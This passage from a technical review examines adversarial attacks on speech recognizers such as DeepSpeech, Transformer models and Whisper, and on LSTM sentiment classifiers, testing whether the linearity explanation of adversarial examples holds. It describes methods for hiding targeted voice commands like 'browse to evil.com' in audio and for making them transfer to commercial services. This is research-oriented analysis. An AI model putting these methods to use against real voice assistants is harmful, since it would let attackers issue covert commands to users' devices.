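The recognizer was Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech. Its input is a waveform of 16,000 samples per second, which the preprocessing cuts into 50 frames per second and converts into MFCCs. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), an overview of attacks on speech systems, divides this conversion into four steps. A Fourier transform measures how strong each frequency is, a filter weights the frequencies roughly as human hearing does, a logarithm compresses the result, and a cosine transform keeps the components that hold most of the information. The Fourier and cosine transforms are weighted sums and therefore linear. Most of the nonlinearity comes from taking the magnitude of each frequency and then the logarithm.

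An LSTM reads the frames in order. For each frame it gives a probability to every letter, to the space and to a blank symbol. A three-second clip has 150 frames but may contain only 30 letters, and nobody has marked which frames belong to which letter. The CTC loss deals with this by letting many frame-by-frame sequences stand for the same phrase. To read a sequence, one merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks, so "aab--b", with dashes for blanks, becomes "abb". The probability of a phrase is the sum over all sequences π that reduce to it,

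Pr(phrase) = the sum over π of y₁(π₁) · y₂(π₂) · … · y_N(π_N),

where y_i(π_i) is the probability that the network gives to symbol π_i in frame i. The CTC loss is −ln Pr(phrase).

A decoder then searches for the most probable phrase. There are too many phrases to check them all, so a greedy decoder picks the most likely symbol in each frame, while a beam-search decoder keeps several likely sequences as it goes.

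### Reaching any phrase

Carlini and Wagner wanted the recognizer to transcribe any recording as any phrase, without one wrong letter. The best earlier attack, called Houdini, could only reach phrases that sounded similar to the original. Their attack minimized

‖δ‖² + c · CTC loss(x + δ, target phrase),

where c sets the balance between a quiet perturbation and a successful one. They also capped the loudest sample in δ, and lowered the cap each time the attack succeeded. The gradient ran from the loss back through the LSTM and the MFCCs to the individual samples of the waveform.

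They took the first 100 test clips of Mozilla's Common Voice collection and chose ten wrong phrases for each. All 1,000 attacks succeeded, with a mean distortion of −31 decibels (dB). Carlini and Wagner's decibels compare the loudest sample of the perturbation with the loudest sample of the recording, so −31 dB is an amplitude ratio of

10^(−31/20) ≈ 0.028,

or about 3%. The 95% interval ran from −45 dB to −15 dB, which is 0.6% to 18%.

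This recognizer's nonlinearity did not protect it from an attacker who could compute gradients, though it may have increased the computation the attack required. Generating one adversarial recording took about an hour on a single graphics card, though the card could work on ten at once.

### The single-step test

Carlini and Wagner plotted the CTC loss on a target phrase along two straight lines starting at the same recording. One followed the FGSM direction for lowering that loss, and the other led to an adversarial example that their iterative attack had found.

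Close to the recording, the loss fell faster along the FGSM direction. It soon levelled off, however, and fell no further. The other line started more slowly but eventually brought the loss below 10, where the recognizer produced the target phrase. (If the loss uses natural logarithms, a loss of 10 is a probability of about 0.00005. A phrase can win with so little because an enormous number of rivals share the rest.)

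Carlini and Wagner call this "preliminary evidence" that linearity does not hold for audio. Their plot shows one recording, and they give no success rate for FGSM on the other clips and phrases. They also report that FGSM does work as an untargeted attack, although an optimized attack needs less distortion. So a central prediction of the 2014 argument, that one gradient step should be enough to cause an error, also held for speech.

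Near-linearity also predicts the early lead of the FGSM direction, since FGSM picks the direction of steepest descent for a given maximum norm. The levelling off shows that the CTC loss curves over the distance of a targeted attack. But a loss can curve even when the scores it is computed from are exactly linear, as in logistic regression.

### How one step can fail in a linear model

Logistic regression has only one score to change. A transcription has many letters to change at once, and then a single step can fail at every size even if all the scores are linear. Suppose that a phrase has two letters, that the input is two numbers u and v, both starting at 0, and that the lead of each target letter over its rival is

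s₁ = −1 + 3u + v

s₂ = −1 − u + v.

The attacker needs both s₁ and s₂ to be positive. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−s₁)) + ln(1 + e^(−s₂)). At the start both letters are equally wrong, and the signs of the gradient make FGSM raise u and v by the same amount. This adds four times the step size to s₁, which fixes the first letter. The two changes cancel in s₂, so the second letter stays wrong whatever the step size.

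| Size of step | Loss when u and v both rise (FGSM) | Loss when only v rises |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.63 | 2.63 |
| 0.25 | 2.01 | 2.27 |
| 0.5 | 1.63 | 1.95 |
| 1 | 1.36 | 1.39 |
| 1.5 | 1.32 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1.31 | 0.25 |

The two columns show the same pattern as Carlini and Wagner's curves. FGSM makes more progress at first but then stops improving, while the slower direction overtakes it and reaches the target. An iterative attack with a budget of 1.5 also succeeds. Once s₁ is well above zero, it hardly affects the gradient, so later steps stop increasing u, and the attack settles near u = 0.4 and v = 1.5, where both letters are right.

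DeepSpeech is certainly not linear, and the example doesn't explain what happened in it. But the example does mean that we can't tell from a plateau in the loss whether a recognizer's scores are close to linear. A plot of each frame's logits along the same line, like the one Goodfellow and colleagues made for their maxout network, would be more informative.

### Preprocessing, recurrence, target and distance

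This experiment differs from the usual FGSM experiment on images in several ways at once. The preprocessing is an obvious possible cause of any difference in results, because it includes a logarithm, which is nearly linear for small relative changes and strongly curved for large ones.

If a perturbation adds p to a frequency band of strength A, in phase with the original sound, the logarithm changes by ln(|A + p| / A), while the gradient predicts a change of p/A. In a loud band with A = 1 and p = 0.03, the true change is 0.0296 and the prediction is 0.03. In a quiet band with A = 0.01, the same perturbation changes the logarithm by 1.39, but the prediction is 3. If p is −0.03 instead, the prediction is −3, but the logarithm rises by 0.69 because the perturbation cancels the original sound and replaces it with a louder one. FGSM changes every sample by the same amount, in pauses as much as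 in vowels, so it inevitably perturbs such quiet stretches. The preprocessing could therefore make the recognizer very nonlinear even without the LSTM, though Carlini and Wagner did not measure its contribution.

Carlini and Wagner don't give the number of LSTM layers, so "many rounds" could mean layers or the 50 frames that an LSTM processes for each second of sound, which comes to 250 steps for a five-second clip. Abdullah and colleagues argue that vanishing or exploding gradients make recurrent networks harder to attack. They don't test this experimentally, and Carlini and Wagner's iterative attack reached the target every time using gradients sent through the same unrolled LSTM, so those gradients were good enough to follow. The plot can't show whether the LSTM made the gradients change too quickly for one long step.

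The target was also much harder to reach than a wrong label. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters, and Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only if every character matched. If an attack got each character right 90% of the time, independently, it would get all 20 right only 12% of the time. An untargeted attack needs just one mistake, so they remark that making a recognizer write "sentense" for "sentence" would count.

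In their other experiments, the perturbation needed varied more than twentyfold in amplitude with the target, although the MFCCs and the LSTM stayed the same. Making the recognizer transcribe nothing took a perturbation below −45 dB, or about 0.6% of the peak amplitude. Ordinary phrases took −31 dB on average. Phrases with fifty characters per second, the most that the recognizer can output, took −18 dB, or 13%. A function that is nearly linear for perturbations of 0.6% may be far from linear at 13%.

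The CTC loss also makes attacks harder. If the recognizer already reads "ABCX" and the target is "ABCD", the loss still rewards making the A more like an A. Carlini and Wagner switched to a loss that ignores characters once they are right and gives harder characters more weight. This lowered the average distortion to −38 dB, or 1.3%, but the resulting examples were reliable only against a greedy decoder. FGSM took its single step on the CTC loss, which may explain part of its failure.

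A cleaner experiment would change one of these factors at a time. One could use FGSM to change a single letter of the transcript instead of a whole phrase, or add the perturbation to the MFCCs instead of the waveform, which would bypass the preprocessing but keep the LSTM.

### Targeted single steps on image classifiers

Image classifiers are a partial control because they usually have no recurrence, MFCCs or CTC loss. If targeted single-step attacks also fail on image classifiers, their failure on speech recognition models is weak evidence that those models are unusual.

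In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) again used Inception v3 and the ImageNet validation photographs, and aimed single-step and iterative attacks at the least likely label. The iterative attacks took two or three steps at a budget of 2 (out of 255) and 20 steps at a budget of 16. Without an attack, the classifier was right about 78% of the time.

| Accuracy of Inception v3 under attack | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
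|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely label | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Many steps towards the least likely label | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Many steps away from the correct label | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

The single-step attack does most of its damage within a budget of 2 and then levels off, doing slightly less damage at 16 than at 8. This plateau, in a convolutional network that processes pixels directly, looks much like the one in speech. The gap between the single-step and iterative attacks is 7.5 percentage points at the smallest budget and 29 at the largest, as one would expect if the gradient at the original input predicts the loss fairly well nearby but poorly farther away.

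The table also shows that extra steps help more with some losses than with others. Taking many steps away from the correct label did hardly more damage than taking one step towards the least likely label. Any wrong label counts as a success for the attacker, so the table doesn't show how often the single step produced its target label.

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) measured how often attacks produced a chosen target label. They attacked five ImageNet classifiers with 100 photographs, giving each photograph a target label very different in meaning from its true one. An attack of 100 steps reached the target every time, at an average distortion of about 23 on a scale of 0 to 255. With a single step, most images never received the target label, however large the distortion. Untargeted single-step attacks worked well,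 and those that followed the gradient itself left each classifier at most 5% accurate at about the same distortion.

In speech too, one step is enough to cause an error but usually misses a chosen target, and many steps reach the target. Carlini and Wagner took FGSM's success on images as proof that image classifiers are locally linear. If a failed targeted step refutes linearity for speech, it should also refute it for these image classifiers.

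Liu and colleagues give a geometric explanation. A single step can only search along one line, and a line passes through the regions of few labels. For one photograph, they mapped the labels on a flat slice of image space, with one axis along one classifier's gradient and the other in a random direction. No classifier gave more than 21 of its 1,000 labels across the whole slice. The gradient was untargeted, so the map supports their explanation only indirectly. But the same reasoning would apply much more strongly to phrases, which vastly outnumber labels.

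Liu and colleagues also found direct signs of nonlinearity. Moving backwards along the gradient, which should make a classifier more certain of the correct label, led to a wrong label much sooner than moving in a random direction. They attribute this to the gradient changing direction as the distortion grows. The simplest interpretation is that these image classifiers are not linear over such distances either, although exactly linear logits could also produce a wrong label this way if another class's logit grew even faster than the correct one's.

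A smaller experiment in *Mathematical Analysis of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) points the same way. It used repeated targeted FGSM steps to try to make a CIFAR-10 classifier label cats as dogs. With ten iterations, success rose as ε grew to 0.015 and then fell, but adding iterations always helped. Ten iterations are often enough for images. In the *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), one team ran ten-step targeted attacks on 1,000 images. The attacks generally succeeded when the attacker had the model's weights, even if the model had been adversarially trained.

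Speech still seems harder to attack, given that Carlini and Wagner allowed 5,000 steps. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, though, because Carlini and Wagner used their steps both to reach the target phrase and to make the perturbation quieter.

### A recurrent recognizer and a Transformer

If the LSTM makes the single-step attack fail, FGSM should do relatively better against a recognizer without one. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021) attacked two recognizers that allow a rough comparison. DeepSpeech 2 has convolutional and recurrent layers and uses the CTC loss. The other recognizer, built with the Espresso toolkit, is a Transformer, which has no recurrent layers and uses attention to relate all parts of a sequence to one another. Its encoder turns the sound into a sequence of vectors, and its decoder writes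 the text from them piece by piece.

Żelasko and colleagues trained both models on 960 hours of LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded books, and attacked them on 100 test recordings. They compared FGSM with a seven-step attack at the same maximum perturbation norms, and aimed both attacks at random phrases about as long as the true ones. They measured the damage with the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Extra words can push it above 100%.

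| Word error rate | No attack | FGSM, 0.001 | 7 steps, 0.001 | FGSM, 0.01 | 7 steps, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 2 (recurrent) | 10.9% | 34.6% | 46.4% | 77.9% | 97.5% |
| Transformer, standard training | 4.4% | 10.2% | 7.9% | 65.3% | 22.6% |
| Transformer, no label smoothing | 4.1% | 8.3% | 11.5% | 22.2% | 58.6% |

The perturbation budgets are in units of waveform amplitude, which normally ranges from −1 to 1, so a perturbation of 0.001 is very quiet. A single-step attack at that budget tripled the recurrent recognizer's error rate, and one at 0.01 made most of the transcription wrong.

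For the Transformer with standard training, FGSM did more damage than the seven-step attack, which can be a sign of gradient masking. Żelasko and colleagues traced this to label smoothing, a technique that trains the network to leave a little probability on every wrong symbol. When they trained the Transformer without it, the seven-step attack was stronger at both budgets. The way errors were measured may also have favored FGSM. The attacks aimed at a target phrase, while the error rate in the table compares the output with the true phrase, so accidental errors count too. FGSM could cause more of these because its perturbation is louder: it changes practically every sample by the full budget, while seven smaller steps may partly undo one another.

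The Transformer without label smoothing is therefore the better comparison for DeepSpeech 2, which is recurrent. At a budget of 0.001, FGSM caused 67% as many additional errors as the seven-step attack on DeepSpeech 2 and 57% as many on the Transformer. At 0.01, the figures were 77% and 33%. FGSM came closer to the iterative attack on the recurrent network, which is the opposite of what one would expect if recurrence were the main obstacle to a single-step attack.

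The recognizers in this comparison differ in size, accuracy and training loss as well as in recurrence. At the larger budget, the seven-step attack had already brought DeepSpeech 2 to an error rate of 97.5%, which left little room for further errors and makes FGSM look stronger by comparison. The difference at the smaller budget is modest and comes from 100 recordings. It casts doubt on the LSTM as the reason, but does not show that recurrent recognizers are more linear than Transformers.

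The two recognizers behaved alike under targeted attacks. Żelasko and colleagues also computed the word error rate against the attacker's phrase, which would be 0% for a perfect targeted attack. This rate stayed close to 100% on both recognizers with FGSM and the seven-step attack. A longer attack reduced it to 5.1% on DeepSpeech 2 and 4.0% on the Transformer. On DeepSpeech 2, the longer attack used up to 100 steps to reach the phrase, then 25 more to hide the perturbation beneath louder sounds.

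A targeted single step fails on a speech recognizer without recurrent layers, so an LSTM isn't needed for the result Carlini and Wagner reported, although it may have contributed in their case. The Transformer also takes features computed from the waveform as input, so this experiment can't rule out the preprocessing as a cause. Because seven steps also failed, the result is weak evidence about linearity in particular. An attack on a whole phrase may need many small corrections even where each gradient is fairly reliable.

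The longer attack used louder perturbations on the Transformer than on DeepSpeech 2. Żelasko and colleagues started it with a cap of 0.75 on the Transformer and 0.01 on DeepSpeech 2, and they mention that the perturbations for the Transformer were large, so the nearly equal success rates don't mean that the two models were equally easy to attack. Their claim that the weakest seven-step attack "completely breaks" DeepSpeech is also hard to reconcile with their figures, in which a budget of 0.0001 raises its error rate only from 10.9% to 15.2%.

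### Whisper

Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, attacked Whisper, a stronger family of recognizers that OpenAI released in 2022. Whisper is an encoder-decoder Transformer, and OpenAI trained its multilingual versions on about 680,000 hours of speech. Olivier and Raj ran a 200-step untargeted attack on 75 LibriSpeech recordings and, for comparison, added white noise to the recordings. They ran the same tests on a Transformer from the SpeechBrain toolkit that was trained only on LibriSpeech.

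They controlled the size of the perturbation with the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the Euclidean norm of the recording with that of the perturbation. The perturbation's norm is 1% of the recording's at 40 dB, 1.8% at 35 dB, and equal to it at 0 dB. These values aren't directly comparable to Carlini and Wagner's decibel figures, which compare the loudest samples rather than overall loudness.

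| Model | Word error rate, clean | White noise, 0 dB | Attack, 40 dB | Attack, 35 dB | Targeted attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain Transformer | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% | 75.9% | 100% |
| Whisper tiny | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 103% | 82.3% |
| Whisper small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 75.4% | 52.9% |
| Whisper medium | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% | 49.5% | 64.7% |
| Whisper large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 45.3% | 82.4% |

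In every row for Whisper, the adversarial perturbation at 40 dB did slightly more damage than white noise 100 times its size. The dot-product argument predicts a contrast of this kind. A ten-second recording has 160,000 samples, and for a linear unit with equal weights, an aligned perturbation would be as effective as typical random noise about 400 times its size. The observed factor of 100 is well within that, but it doesn't test linearity, because any network with a few very sensitive directions would show a similar contrast. Olivier and Raj used 200 steps and no single-step attack, so we can't tell from their results how much of the damage the first gradient could have done.

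For the targeted attack, Olivier and Raj tried to make each model transcribe 17 recordings as "OK Google, browse to evil.com", the kind of command made familiar by Carlini and Wagner's work. The attack ran for up to 2,000 steps and produced the exact phrase for between 9 and 17 of the recordings, depending on the model. Olivier and Raj say they counted only successes with a signal-to-noise ratio above 30 dB, but the average ratios they report for the medium and large multilingual models are 29.5 and 26.6 dB, so the success rates for those two may be too high.

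The original form of the attack had trouble with Whisper, and the reason bears on the 2018 test. When Olivier and Raj looked into it, they found that the first piece of text was much harder to push towards the target than the rest. They changed the loss to

(1 / (L + 1)) · (2ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_L),

where L is the number of pieces in the target and ℓ_i is the loss on piece i, so that the first piece counted double. This was enough to make the attack work well. One stubborn requirement among many had held up the whole phrase, much as the second letter does in the linear example, in a network without any LSTM.

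Whisper's multilingual models also offer a much simpler target, because they identify the language before transcribing, which is ordinary classification with one label per recording. Olivier and Raj attacked only this label, at 45 dB and with 30 steps, to make Whisper medium identify recordings as English, Tagalog or Serbian. Error rates rose above 100% for recordings in Armenian and Lithuanian, on which Whisper had little training, and increased by 16 to 60 percentage points for the languages it handled best. They don't report how often the model predicted the intended language, so the results aren't directly comparable with those of the attack on whole phrases. Still, targeting one label required far fewer steps and a quieter perturbation than targeting a sentence, on the same kind of network with the same preprocessing.

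They also found a single perturbation that worked on many recordings. They optimized it on 70 sentences in seven languages to make Whisper identify the language as Serbian, then added it to other recordings at about 40 dB, where it raised the word error rate by 20 to 40 points in every language. In an exactly linear model, one perturbation would work on every input. Whisper's gradient surely varies between recordings, but the gradients apparently have enough in common for one perturbation to work on many of them.

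## Whether adversarial examples transfer between models in images and speech

Adversarial examples made for one model often fool others, although a perturbation that works on many recordings may still depend on one model's quirks. Goodfellow and colleagues presented linearity as the first explanation for this transfer between models, so transfer is a way to test it. Speech looks like a difficult case for the linear explanation, because examples made by following one recognizer's gradient have mostly failed on others.

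### The argument from shared weights

Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesize that trained networks all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. That classifier learns roughly the same weights from different samples of the data because learning algorithms generalize. If the networks resemble it, a perturbation made for one network should push the others towards the same wrong class.

Take two linear units with weights w and v. A perturbation made for the first, η = ε · sign(w), changes the output of the second by v · η. If every weight in both units has size m, and their signs agree on a fraction q of the n inputs, the largest possible change is

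ε · m · n · (2q − 1).

In the earlier digit example, εmn is 9.8. If the signs agree on 80% of the pixels, the second unit's output still shifts by 5.9, which is enough to overturn a score of 5. If they agree on only half the pixels, the contributions cancel. The two models therefore don't need to match closely, as long as the signs agree on more than half the pixels and ε is large enough.

To test their idea, Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits for a deep maxout network and gave them to a softmax classifier, which is linear, and an RBF network, which is not. Of the digits that the maxout network misclassified, the softmax classifier assigned the same wrong class to 54.6% and the RBF network to 16.0%. Much of this gap arose because the RBF network made fewer mistakes. When a model and the maxout network were both wrong, they gave the same answer 84.6% of the time for the softmax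 classifier and 54.3% for the RBF network. Dividing the first pair of percentages by the second implies that the softmax classifier misclassified about 65% of the digits that the maxout network got wrong, and the RBF network about 29%.

The 84.6% figure would be expected if the maxout network behaved much like a linear classifier. The RBF figure is harder to interpret. Two models choosing at random among nine wrong digits would agree 11% of the time, but real mistakes cluster, since almost any classifier would mistake a damaged 4 for a 9. Goodfellow and colleagues give no baseline that allows for this. They note that the RBF network also agreed with the softmax classifier 53.6% of the time, and conclude that its behavior has a strong linear component. That may be true, but if agreement with a nonlinear model also counts as a sign of linearity, it is hard to see what result would have counted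 against the hypothesis. They acknowledge that the hypothesis doesn't explain every shared mistake.

Two other results suggest that the shared weights are less stable than the argument requires. In Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 experiments, adversarial digits fooled a network trained on different data less than half as often as one trained on the same data. Goodfellow and colleagues found that digits made for an adversarially trained maxout network caused a 40.9% error rate on the original network, less than half the rate from a direct attack.

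Non-robust features explain the same agreement without assuming linearity. If perturbations alter predictive patterns, as the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues suggests, they should fool any network that relies on those patterns, whether its response to them is linear or nonlinear. Both accounts predict that the maxout and softmax models will agree, but only the shared-feature account predicts transfer between two strongly nonlinear networks trained on the same data.

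### Near-total failure in speech

For their 2020 survey, Abdullah and colleagues tested transfer between speech recognizers under conditions that should have favored it. They trained nine copies of DeepSpeech on the same recordings, varying only the random seed. Then they used Carlini and Wagner's method to attack 98 recordings that every copy transcribed correctly, with 11 target phrases such as "open the door".

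This produced 17,243 adversarial recordings, some with little distortion and some with a lot. None made another copy output the target phrase, even among its ten most likely transcriptions. Using the same random seed made no difference, which Abdullah and colleagues attribute to small random variations in how graphics processors carry out the training. They repeated the test with an iterative attack under a maximum-norm limit, and none of the resulting 239,968 recordings transferred either.

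Adversarial examples did transfer to other copies of the recognizer when the target was much closer to the original. For a recording of "Mary had a little lamb", the target might be the recognizer's second choice, "Mary belittled a lamb". With second choices as targets, 6.5% of the low-confidence examples and 40% of the high-confidence ones transferred. With third choices, the figures were 3.0% and 31%. Pushing an example further past the first model's decision boundary therefore made transfer much more likely, as the linear account would predict.

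Abdullah and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of transferring adversarial examples comes from some inherent property of speech recognizers. But they counted a transfer only if the second recognizer produced the whole target phrase, so a single wrong character meant failure. They could therefore count zero transfers even if the perturbations often pushed the second recognizer's output closer to the target.

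Żelasko and colleagues also found limited transfer between two speech recognizers, DeepSpeech 2 and a Transformer. These models differ in many ways, so we can't tell from this result what limited the transfer.

### Changing one part of the recognizer at a time

Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, looked for the cause of limited transfer by changing parts of the recognizer. They began with DeepSpeech, but transfer stayed at 0% whatever they removed, so they built a small recognizer with about 250,000 parameters and trained it on one-second recordings of the numbers one to nine. It computed MFCCs, passed them through a recurrent layer, and output a sequence of characters.

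They trained five copies with identical settings, including the seed. For each copy, they made adversarial recordings aimed at every wrong number, with no limit on the size of the perturbation. They kept only the recordings with a confidence above 99% and tried them on the other four copies. On average, 42% transferred. They then made one change at a time, retraining all five copies after each.

| Change to the small recognizer | Targeted examples that transferred |
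|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Trainable layers in place of MFCCs | 60% |
| Convolutional layer in place of the recurrent layer | 88% |
| One label per recording in place of a character sequence | 99% |
| Pictures of digits in place of recordings | 19% |
| 30 possible words in place of 9 | 19% |
| Four numbers per recording in place of one | 4% |

The rise from 42% to 88% is the best evidence here that recurrence hinders transfer. It is weaker evidence about LSTMs, because the recurrent layer tested had no gates. Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues expect LSTMs to reduce transfer further because LSTMs have more parameters, but they didn't test this. The result also doesn't show that nonlinearity is the cause. A recurrent layer makes the output at each frame depend on earlier frames, and replacing it with a convolutional layer removes most of that dependence. A linear recurrence would create the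 same dependence, and two copies of it could learn to combine the frames differently.

The version with one label per recording kept both the MFCCs and the recurrent layer, yet 99% of the examples transferred, so neither component is enough to prevent transfer. Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues also trained full-sized recognizers without recurrence on LibriSpeech, using a design called wav2letter. None of their adversarial examples transferred, so removing recurrence isn't enough to restore transfer either.

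If each of the four numbers transferred independently at the original rate of 42%, all four would transfer 0.42⁴ ≈ 3% of the time, close to the observed 4%. Longer phrases could therefore make transfer rare without any change in how nonlinear the recognizer is.

MFCCs had a smaller effect. Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues suggest that MFCCs smooth the decision boundary and make it harder for an attack to transfer. Without MFCCs, transfer fell from 65% after 50 attack iterations to 57% after 500, which they interpret as the attack overfitting to one copy of the model. With MFCCs, transfer stayed constant. Carlini and Wagner had instead seen MFCCs as a source of nonlinearity.

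When the researchers turned each picture of a digit into a single row of pixel values and processed it like a recording, only 19% of the adversarial examples transferred. In a separate test with an ordinary convolutional classifier for MNIST, all the examples did. The difference in transfer between images and speech therefore seems to depend heavily on the processing and the form of the output, although computing MFCCs from a row of pixels is artificial.

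### More robust perturbations

Another explanation is that the perturbations were too fragile to transfer. In *SoK: A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) suspected that the earlier examples had overfitted to DeepSpeech. They used Carlini and Wagner's approach on DeepSpeech 0.1.0, but added a noise model to make the perturbations more robust, and tested the results on later versions of DeepSpeech and on Microsoft's commercial recognizer.

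| Target phrase | Successful on DeepSpeech 0.1.0 | Also successful on DeepSpeech 0.2.0 | Also successful on Microsoft's service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is my car | 141 | 140 | 120 |
| How is the weather | 78 | 13 | 75 |
| Open the front door | 59 | 10 | 13 |
| Open the website | 69 | 0 | 30 |
| Turn off the light | 92 | 0 | 87 |

These results show that gradient-based attacks on speech can transfer. Chen and colleagues conclude that the robustness of the perturbation may matter more than how similar the models are. The last row supports this, since the examples failed completely on a later version of the same recognizer but usually worked on Microsoft's. But robustness can't be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues treated all five phrases the same way, yet transfer to DeepSpeech 0.2.0 ranged from 0% to 99%.

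The perturbations were also loud. For the first four phrases, the signal-to-noise ratio was about 4 to 12 decibels. By the usual definition, this means the perturbation's Euclidean norm was between a quarter and two thirds of the recording's, compared with 1% to 2% in the attacks on Whisper. A perturbation that strong may contain recognizable traces of the target phrase. If so, a second recognizer might transcribe the phrase from those traces, and the transfer would be little evidence that the two models share a weakness.

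Guo, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Transferable Audio Adversarial Attack via Ensemble Methods*, attacked three recognizers together: DeepSpeech, Kaldi and Lingvo. One version of their attack followed the gradient of a randomly chosen model at each step, and the other averaged the three gradients, giving less weight to larger ones. They hid four commands in music clips and tested 20 clips on each of three commercial services. On average, 13.7 of the 20 clips succeeded with random choice and 11.7 with averaging. An attack on DeepSpeech alone averaged 2 successes out of 20, but that average covers five services.

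The improvement makes sense if each model's gradient combines a direction that the models share with one specific to that model. When several models are used, the specific parts partly cancel while the shared part adds up. This would work for linear classifiers with slightly different weights and for nonlinear networks that rely on the same features.

Using several models may not be necessary. When Guo and colleagues attacked Kaldi alone but set a random half of the input values to zero at each step, 11 to 13 of 20 examples succeeded on the same three services. Without this step or any added noise, only one or two did. However, they checked each example against the services every ten iterations while making it, and counted a success if the service recognized the command. This was an easier test than sending one finished recording to an unfamiliar recognizer.

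Guo and colleagues attribute poor transfer in speech to "irregular and unstable" decision boundaries. They infer this from attacks in which some phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, were harder to turn into the target than others, in a pattern that varied between models. But they didn't measure the boundaries' curvature, and linear models with different weights could also produce these differences. Their own illustration depends on every phoneme changing correctly, since one that falls short can spoil the whole command.

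### Whether poor transfer counts against linearity

Poor transfer in speech is only weak evidence against the linear explanation. The explanation predicts that a perturbation made for one recognizer will shift a similar one's output towards the same mistakes, but the large DeepSpeech experiments recorded only whether the shift was enough to change an entire phrase. Attacks on image classifiers also transfer less well when the attacker needs a specific answer. Liu and colleagues reported in 2016 that untargeted examples transferred easily between ImageNet classifiers, but a second classifier almost never gave ordinary targeted examples their target label.

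A more direct test would be to take a perturbation made for one recognizer and calculate its dot product with the gradient of each character's score in another, which gives a linear prediction of how much that score will change. Comparing the predicted changes with the actual ones would show whether the two recognizers share harmful directions and whether the second responds to them nearly linearly, even if no complete phrase transfers.

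The case for LSTM nonlinearity is no stronger. Recurrence reduced transfer in one small recognizer, but that recognizer had no LSTM, and nobody measured its linearity. The 2022 paper *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* lists how LSTMs compare with Transformers among the questions that research on speech attacks had left largely unanswered.

Later work also makes it doubtful that speech recognition inherently resists transfer. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) and *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models* report that targeted examples do transfer between recognizers that use self-supervised learning, in which a model first learns from recordings without transcripts. This goes against the prediction by Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues that real-world recognizers would probably remain resistant.

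A shared pre-trained model could be one reason adversarial examples transfer between newer models. Two recognizers that inherit most of their weights from the same model are likely to have similar gradients, however linear or nonlinear they are. The 2020 survey suggested that examples might transfer between a pre-trained recognizer and a fine-tuned version of it, because fine-tuning changes the decision boundaries only slightly. *TransferBreaker* (2026) studies how to prevent transfer in fine-tuned recognizers.

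## Attacks on text and time-series models, and comparisons between architectures

Attacks on text and time-series classifiers are easier to interpret than attacks on speech recognizers, because there is no audio preprocessing and the attacker only needs to change one label instead of producing a whole target phrase. Many of the text classifiers are LSTMs.

### An LSTM that judges film reviews

In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) trained an LSTM to label film reviews as positive or negative. The network converts each word into an embedding, a list of 128 numbers, and feeds the embeddings to an LSTM layer one at a time. It then averages the LSTM's outputs over all the words and turns the average into two class probabilities.

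Once the network is unrolled, the chain rule gives the derivative of its output with respect to every coordinate of every embedding. If embeddings could take any value, an attacker could use FGSM at this point. But a review has to consist of real words, so Papernot and colleagues' attack picks a word with embedding x and replaces it with the dictionary word whose embedding z comes closest to satisfying

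sign(x − z) = sign(derivatives of the current class's output with respect to x).

The attack repeats this for other words until the label changes. It changed the label of all 2,000 training reviews, replacing an average of 9.18 words in reviews that averaged 71.06 words. Replacing "I" with "Excellent" was enough to change the label of "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night".

Restricting the attacker to real words weakens the attack less than one might expect. If the signs were random, a typical word would match 64 of the 128 signs, but the best of 10,000 words would match about 86. Matching two thirds of the signs shifts a linear unit with weights of equal magnitude by about a third of the maximum. A word swap also moves each coordinate much further than an invisible change to a pixel would.

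The algorithm as printed uses the derivatives at the original review, even after it has replaced several words. If the code did the same, the first gradient was still a useful guide after an average of nine large changes, which is evidence for near-linearity. In a network where early words strongly alter the gates for later ones, that gradient should soon become inaccurate. However, the algorithm keeps every replacement whether or not it helped, and Papernot and colleagues report no results for random replacements, so we can't tell how many of the nine contributed.

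The task and the network's design also made the attack easier. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that LSTMs trained on sentiment keep roughly a running total of good and bad words, and "Excellent" adds a large positive amount to that total. The averaging layer gives each word a direct route to the output through its own time step, so a long chain of gates matters less here than in a network that uses only the final state.

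The 100% success rate may not hold for new reviews, because Papernot and colleagues report the attack only on training reviews, and the LSTM had overfitted to those. It classified all of them correctly but only 78.21% of 500 test reviews.

In *Crafting Adversarial Attacks on Recurrent Neural Networks*, Anderson, Bartolo and Tandon tried a similar attack on reviews that their LSTM had not been trained on. Accuracy fell from 82.24% on the full test set to 39.86% on an attacked subset, which their results table lists as 291 reviews. If the subset was typical, the LSTM still correctly classified about half of the reviews it would normally get right.

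Their network predicts from the LSTM's final output, without averaging. But they allowed at most 35 replacements and chose words near the end of the review because they expected the LSTM to have forgotten earlier ones. The changes passed through relatively few time steps, so the experiment is a weak test of whether long recurrence makes gradients unreliable.

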